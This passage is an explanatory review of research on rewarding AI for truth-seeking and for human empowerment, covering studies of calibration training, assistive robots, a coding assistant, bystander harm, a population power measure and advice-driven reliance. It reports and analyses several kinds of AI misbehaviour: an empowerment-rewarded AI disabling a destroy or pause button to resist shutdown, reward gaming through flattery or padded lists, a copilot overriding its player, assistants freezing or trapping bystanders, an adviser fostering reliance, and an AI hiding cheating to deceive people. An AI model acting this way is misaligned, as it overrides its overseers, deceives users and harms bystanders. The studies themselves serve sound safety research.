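The remaining hope is that a model trained on questions with available answers will become more truth-seeking on other questions. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's AI Safety Fellows programme published in January 2026, tested this. It distinguishes truth-seeking from honesty with the example of a chatbot in 1543, trained mostly on church texts, that is asked whether Copernicus is right. If the chatbot trusts the Pope and says no, it is honest, but to be truth-seeking it would have to question what its training taught it and weigh the astronomical evidence.

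The study lists seven ways to fall short of this and tries to measure each one.

| Failure | How the study measures it |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | An AI judge that uses a debate |
| Avoiding conclusions that might offend | The same judge |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judge |
| Confirmation bias | Whether the model's starting belief predicts how its belief will change |
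| Sycophancy within the model's reasoning | Whether reasoning gets worse when a user states an opinion |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Whether another model can predict its answers from its other answers |
| Vague claims that nothing could disprove | Whether an answer helps to predict facts found elsewhere |

The measure of confirmation bias relies on the fact that a rational reasoner's confidence in a claim may go up or down with further thought, but the average change should be zero. Suppose a model starts out 70% sure of various claims and, after thinking them over, ends up 80% sure on average. An observer could have predicted that rise, so the model is reasoning towards what it already believed. The test works without knowing which claims are true.

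The measure of vagueness failed because different predictor models disagreed about which answers were useful, and the results did not correlate with LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots based on users' votes. The measure of consistency did correlate with LMArena, which the study counts in its favour, but this is partly a test of whether people like a model's answers. The AI judge's ratings correlated with people's ratings at about 0.6, which makes them a fair substitute for human judgement but not independent of it.

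The researchers then trained models on some measures and tested them on the others. About half the time, the training had no benefit on a measure it had not targeted or made it worse. Training on one measure clearly improved another in only two cases. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced confusion on such questions, and training for forecasting accuracy made forecasts more consistent. Training on other measures never made forecasts more accurate. Across system prompts, forecasting accuracy also did not correlate with accuracy in judging academic papers.

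Brier training made the model's forecasts better calibrated and better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. It also made the model somewhat less inclined to avoid awkward conclusions. That result is the closest these experiments come to testing whether outcome rewards make a model less likely to tell people what they want to hear. The study calls its results preliminary, and a small improvement on one measure is weak evidence for training a whole chatbot this way.

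### Questions that no outcome settles

People often ask chatbots for advice. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to open a bakery. The chatbot could estimate the chance that the bakery will still be open in three years, and a developer could later score that estimate. But whether a 40% chance justifies leaving her job depends on how much she wants a bakery, what her family needs and how she would feel about never having tried. No later event would show that "go ahead" was the correct answer, because a reasonable decision can still end in failure and nobody will find out how the other choice would have turned out.

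Scoring the advice by what happens afterwards would make matters worse, because a chatbot that forecast failure could improve its score by discouraging the user until she gave up. Using only old, settled cases avoids this, but the chatbot then learns about other people's bakeries rather than the user's, and a record that a bakery closed doesn't show whether its owner was glad to have opened it.

Peer prediction doesn't require a known outcome, but agreement among models is weak evidence about values. For example, models trained on similar text and similar human ratings may share a preference for cautious advice, and an expert could learn to predict that preference. It is also discouraging that the correlation in the humanities was near zero even though those questions had answers.

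*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a more promising reward for such questions. A program lists the considerations in a person's written argument and rewards the model for the share of them that it mentions. The model isn't penalized for adding others or reaching a different conclusion, so it can learn from people without having to agree with them. Models trained this way on material that included online debates, books and research papers improved substantially on other kinds of questions. They got better at thinking of considerations, but not obviously better at weighing them. Adding Brier training afterward worked poorly, although the researchers had expected the two methods to complement each other.

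This reward still relies on people to write the arguments, and a model could game it by listing as many considerations as possible. It also doesn't prevent flattery. A chatbot could earn the full reward by mentioning the rent, the long hours and the failure rate of new bakeries, and then tell the user that someone with her talent has nothing to worry about.

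## Experiments with AI rewarded for human empowerment

Even if a chatbot can't say whether someone should leave her job to open a bakery, it could make the decision less drastic. It might find premises with a short lease, or help her ask her employer for part-time hours, so that she can try the business without giving up her income. A reward for human empowerment is meant to encourage this kind of help, because the AI gets more reward when she has more options. The AI doesn't need her ratings or have to guess which outcome she wants.

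### Clearing a path without guessing the goal

Researchers who build assistive robots have mostly tried to infer people's goals from their actions. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, were apparently the first to try human empowerment with real people instead. Their AI receives

reward = task reward + c × the person's empowerment

The task reward covers whatever matters regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how heavily empowerment counts.

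One example is a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, B and C lead to different places, and D leads to the same place as C. A robot that wrongly guesses the person wants B will open only B, which doesn't help someone who wants C. A robot rewarded for the person's empowerment opens B and C, and gets no extra reward for opening A or D.

The experiment placed a simulated person on a grid, hemmed in by four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. Each method had 100 trials with randomly placed goals.

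| How the assistant chose its moves | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guessing between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guessing among all the squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raising the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing assistant failed when it moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new clue, and neither made further progress. An assistant that counts the person's options would move the block, because the block takes up a square she could otherwise reach. This assistant is slower because it clears space in general rather than a particular route. Du and colleagues accept that guessing is better when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

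They then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could override the player's controls. It was rewarded for landing at the site but couldn't see where the site was. Each person played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that was also rewarded for a rough proxy for empowerment, based on how widely the craft's final position varied over ten random continuations. Players landed 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second, which had learned to slow and steady the craft.

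When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, presumably because a craft in the air can still go to many places and a landed one can't. The player had no use for those options. The researchers avoided the problem by choosing the value of c with which simulated pilots landed most often, so they used a known goal, landing, to decide how much empowerment was enough.

### A coding assistant that stops at a choice

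A person writing text has too many possible futures to count. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, found a way to avoid this counting for computer code. When a programmer types something predictable, her typing has little influence on how the program turns out. An assistant could write the predictable parts and stop where she has a real choice to make.

To train such an assistant, they take a finished program and cut it at a random point. A language model calculates the probability of the text that followed the cut, and the assistant learns to supply the longest stretch for which

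−log₂ p(stretch) < η

In the simulated tests, η was 0.32, which means the combined probability of the words the assistant writes must be above about 80%. If the model gives the next four words probabilities of 95%, 95%, 90% and 40%, the first three have a combined probability of 81%, and adding the fourth lowers it to 32%. The assistant therefore learns to write the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

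The link to empowerment is looser than the name suggests. The information that a programmer's next word carries about the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty about that word, so a predictable word must have little influence on what follows. But some unpredictable words also have little influence. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to guess but rarely matters. Some predictable choices do matter. If most programmers store passwords carelessly, the assistant will learn to do so without asking.

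The method needs only text that people have written, with no ratings and no record of which suggestions they accepted. In these experiments, Gemma-3-27B-it, a Google model standing in for the human programmer, wrote the text instead, producing one attempted solution to each of 4,138 competition problems. The researchers did use human opinion to set η, choosing 4 for the main study because people in a pilot study tended to prefer an assistant with that value. This setting allows any stretch of text with a probability above about 6%, so people's preferences had a large effect on where the assistant stopped.

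Ellis and colleagues first tested three assistants with simulated programmers on 554 new problems. With Gemma as the programmer, these assistants helped it solve 17–18% of the problems, compared with 7–10% for the best alternative in each case. The alternatives included untrained assistants and assistants trained on stretches of fixed length. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, the three assistants helped it solve 22–28%, compared with 17–20% for the best alternatives. The simulated programmer never worked alone in these comparisons, so they don't show whether any of the assistants was better than no assistant.

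In the human study, 18 people worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had the new training. The other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per suggestion. Participants preferred the trained assistant 78% of the time. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and they were about half as long.

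People may have preferred the assistant because it interrupted less. A fairer comparison would have been with an assistant trained in some other way to make equally short suggestions, as in the simulated tests. The study also reported what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether they solved the problem, so it mainly measured human approval, even though the method doesn't use approval for training.

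This training doesn't reward the assistant for pleasing people or for correcting them. If a programmer has misread the problem, the most predictable continuation of her code will often build on the mistake. In a conversation, the most predictable reply to a false belief might be to agree with it.

### People the assistant is not helping

A reward based on one person's options doesn't account for other people's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated 400 small grids with walls and boxes, where two simulated people walked to their own goals and got a new goal each time they arrived. The assistant had to help only one of them, the user, and the other was the bystander. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment, looking three steps ahead, with what it would have been if the assistant had moved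 at random.

The table gives the share of grids in which the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment. Each row covers 100 grids.

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

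Their definition counts any reduction, however small, so some of these cases may be trivial or due to chance. An assistant whose moves had no consistent effect on the bystander might reduce her empowerment in roughly half the grids, far below the 96% figure. The two lowest figures suggest that an empowerment assistant with enough freedom often leaves the bystander no worse off, perhaps because clearing the floor helps everyone.

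Yang and colleagues examined the worst cases. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stayed in it. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed that corner. Assistants that could freeze people did so when the bystander moved near the user. The empowerment reward gave them less reason to do this, because its formula already assumed that the bystander would move at random and so didn't count her movements as interference.

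As a remedy, the researchers rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 more layouts. The original reward had harmed the bystander in 106 of them, and the new reward raised her empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. The new reward also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which is hard in a crowd, and someone has to decide whether a bystander's options should count as much as those of the person who paid for the assistant.

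### Counting the goals people can reach

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham set out to design a reward for a whole population. They define a goal as any set of states of the world that a person might want, and treat all goals alike. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive their formulas from a list of conditions that a measure of power should meet. For one person they arrive at

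power = log₂ Σ (chance of reaching the goal)²

with the sum running over all possible goals. The exponent can be any number above 1, and they argue for 2. The chance depends on how the AI and other people are likely to behave and on the person's own mistakes, and it counts for slightly less if the goal takes longer to reach.

Under the new measure, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If she instead chooses between two coin tosses, with four different possible results between them, she can get any one result with a probability of at most 1/2. Her power is then log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0, because she can't reliably get any of them. Ordinary empowerment would still be 1 bit, because her choice of coin still affects what happens.

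The new measure also rewards the AI for labelling a person's options. A person facing 32 unlabelled buttons that do different things has 5 bits of ordinary empowerment, whether or not she knows which button does what. If she has to press one at random, her power is essentially zero under the new measure. Labelling the buttons raises that to about 5 bits, so the AI has a reason to explain things and to commit to responding to her predictably.

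The measure also discourages very long menus. Suppose she is 21 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other given option. Her power is 1.8 bits with 5 options, 2.5 with 20, and only 1.6 with 100, so the AI would offer about 20. But she would get what she wanted only about 53% of the time, which many people would find too low. A higher exponent would shorten the menu and reduce her mistakes.

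An AI with this reward would sometimes ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, and each step of delay lowers her score for getting what she meant by 1%. The score is 0.891 if the AI obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the AI asks once.

To combine people, they use

combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × one person's power)

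with the sum running over everyone. The number ξ controls how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. In an earlier version of the work, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, chose ξ = 1. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking away one person's last choice makes her term 1 on its own, so no gain to the other person can compensate.

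That protection doesn't extend to larger groups. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If the AI takes away one person's last choice and gives the other two 10 bits each, the sum falls to about 1.002, which counts as an improvement. The 2026 paper proves that, in general, ξ protects a last choice against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit. Protecting it against gains to eight billion people would require a ξ of about 33, and the AI would then focus almost exclusively on whoever had the least power.

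The two papers report only one experiment, a small one in the 2025 version. A simulated robot shared a grid with one simulated person, who was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The researchers call for independent attempts to make the approach fail, and warn that an AI might come to rely on a convenient but inaccurate model of people.

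### Being switched off

Heitzig and Potham predict that their AI would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it. Suppose a person has 5 bits of power with the AI's help and 2 bits without. A working destroy button gives her one more choice, which adds about 1 bit while she has it. Pressing the button would reduce her power by 3 bits at every later step, so the AI disables it unless it predicts she is very unlikely to use it. A pause reduces her power less because it is temporary, but the AI may disable that button too if it expects long or frequent pauses or estimates that its help is very valuable.

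An AI rewarded for human empowerment would resist shutdown because it calculates that the person is better off with it running, whereas a curious AI would resist so that it could keep learning. But people are most likely to need a destroy button when that calculation is wrong. An AI that greatly overestimates how much it helps people will also overestimate how much they would lose by destroying it.

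### Unwanted options and harmful ones

Because the measure treats all goals alike, the AI can earn reward for options nobody cares about. A choice among 16 kinds of toothpaste is worth 4 bits, while a choice between staying in a bad job and leaving it is worth 1. A designer could give important goals more weight, but would then need some account of what people want. As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest having the AI gradually learn which goals a person is likely to have and weight them accordingly. That would bring back some of the guessing about people's goals that Du and colleagues set out to avoid.

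Empowerment also includes options to do harm. If an AI is rewarded for one user's empowerment, teaching him how to poison a reservoir increases its reward, even if he never does it. A reward that covers everybody is safer, since his neighbours would lose most of their options if he poisoned the reservoir. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to provide the means of self-harm only if it predicts that the person will almost certainly not use them, and to be even less likely to provide the means of harming others.

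Rewarding an AI for human empowerment gives it a better reason to protect people than curiosity does, because death and injury reduce what people can do. But the reward depends on the AI's forecast of how people will behave, and it covers only harms that take away options. For example, it may miss the harm to someone who is lonely or in mild pain, because they may be able to reach as many goals as before.

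### When every option depends on the AI

A person can also lose power to an AI that only talks. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't find the way alone. Adam Oberman, who works at McGill University and LawZero, represents this habit as the share of a person's actions that follow the AI's advice:

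new reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)

Here η is how strongly a message builds the habit and δ is how fast it fades. With η = 0.1 and no fading, reliance grows from 0 to 10%, then 19%, then 27%.

Oberman measures a person's power by the outcomes she can guarantee no matter what the AI says. In his simplest example, she values a hard task and would always choose it over an easy one if left alone. Once she follows the AI's advice in 27% of her actions, a hostile AI could make her do the easy task that often, so she can guarantee the hard one only 73% of the time.

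An adviser rewarded for approval may have a reason to build this reliance. Suppose a flattering message in the first round lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 points, because the message is slightly less useful, and raises her reliance from zero to 1%. People who rely on an adviser rate it more kindly, so each later round earns an extra 0.01 points. Suppose also that approval in each round counts 5% less than in the round before. The extra approval is then worth 0.097 points in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session, so the flattery raises the adviser's total reward only if the session lasts at least 16 rounds.

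A safety check at launch wouldn't catch this, because reliance starts low and rises during the conversation. Ending sessions early enough removes the incentive, but only if her reliance returns to zero before the next session. Wiping the chatbot's memory is easy, but it doesn't erase her habit of relying on it. A fixed limit on reliance would cap how much of her guarantee she could lose, but it wouldn't undo what the advice had already changed, and it isn't obvious how a company could enforce one.

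The result is purely mathematical, and its model leaves out the common case where someone hears a suggestion and then makes a better plan of her own. Oberman's adviser also seeks approval, so he doesn't show that an AI rewarded for human empowerment would build reliance on purpose. But he does identify a risk that such a reward can overlook. If an adviser always recommends what a person would have done anyway, it changes nothing while it stays kind, but she could no longer fully resist it if it stopped being kind.

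Heitzig and Potham measure people's power by what they can achieve given how the AI is expected to behave. If a person can reach 32 goals with the AI's help and 4 without it, her power is 5 bits. Most of that power lasts only as long as the AI and its owner cooperate. If her own skills fade and she can reach only 2 goals alone, her measured power is still 5 bits, but the AI has a stronger reason to keep her from switching it off.

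They suggest having the AI plan as if there were a small chance that it would start acting at random, or even reducing people's power. The AI would then have a reason to teach her to manage without it. Nobody has yet tested whether this works, or how large the assumed chance would have to be.

### Freedom and truth

Human empowerment concerns what people are able to do, so an AI rewarded for it has a reason to tell the truth only where the truth helps them do more. Telling someone which bridge is closed helps her reach her destination. Correcting her belief that the Sun goes round the Earth may not change any goal she can reach, so the AI may get no reward for it. Flattery isn't directly rewarded either. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, flattery lowers the AI's reward if it makes her worse at getting what she wants, but otherwise it isn't penalized.

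In some cases the reward favours deception. Suppose ten villages share a lake, and eight limit their fishing only because they think everyone does, while the other two secretly cheat. If the AI reveals the cheating, everyone may start to overfish, which would empty the lake and leave people with fewer options. Hiding it keeps the lake full. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another in situations like this. They propose a penalty for any gap between what people expect of one another and what the AI predicts they will do. That penalty would be a separate reward for truth, and the designer would have to decide how much weight to give it relative to people's power.
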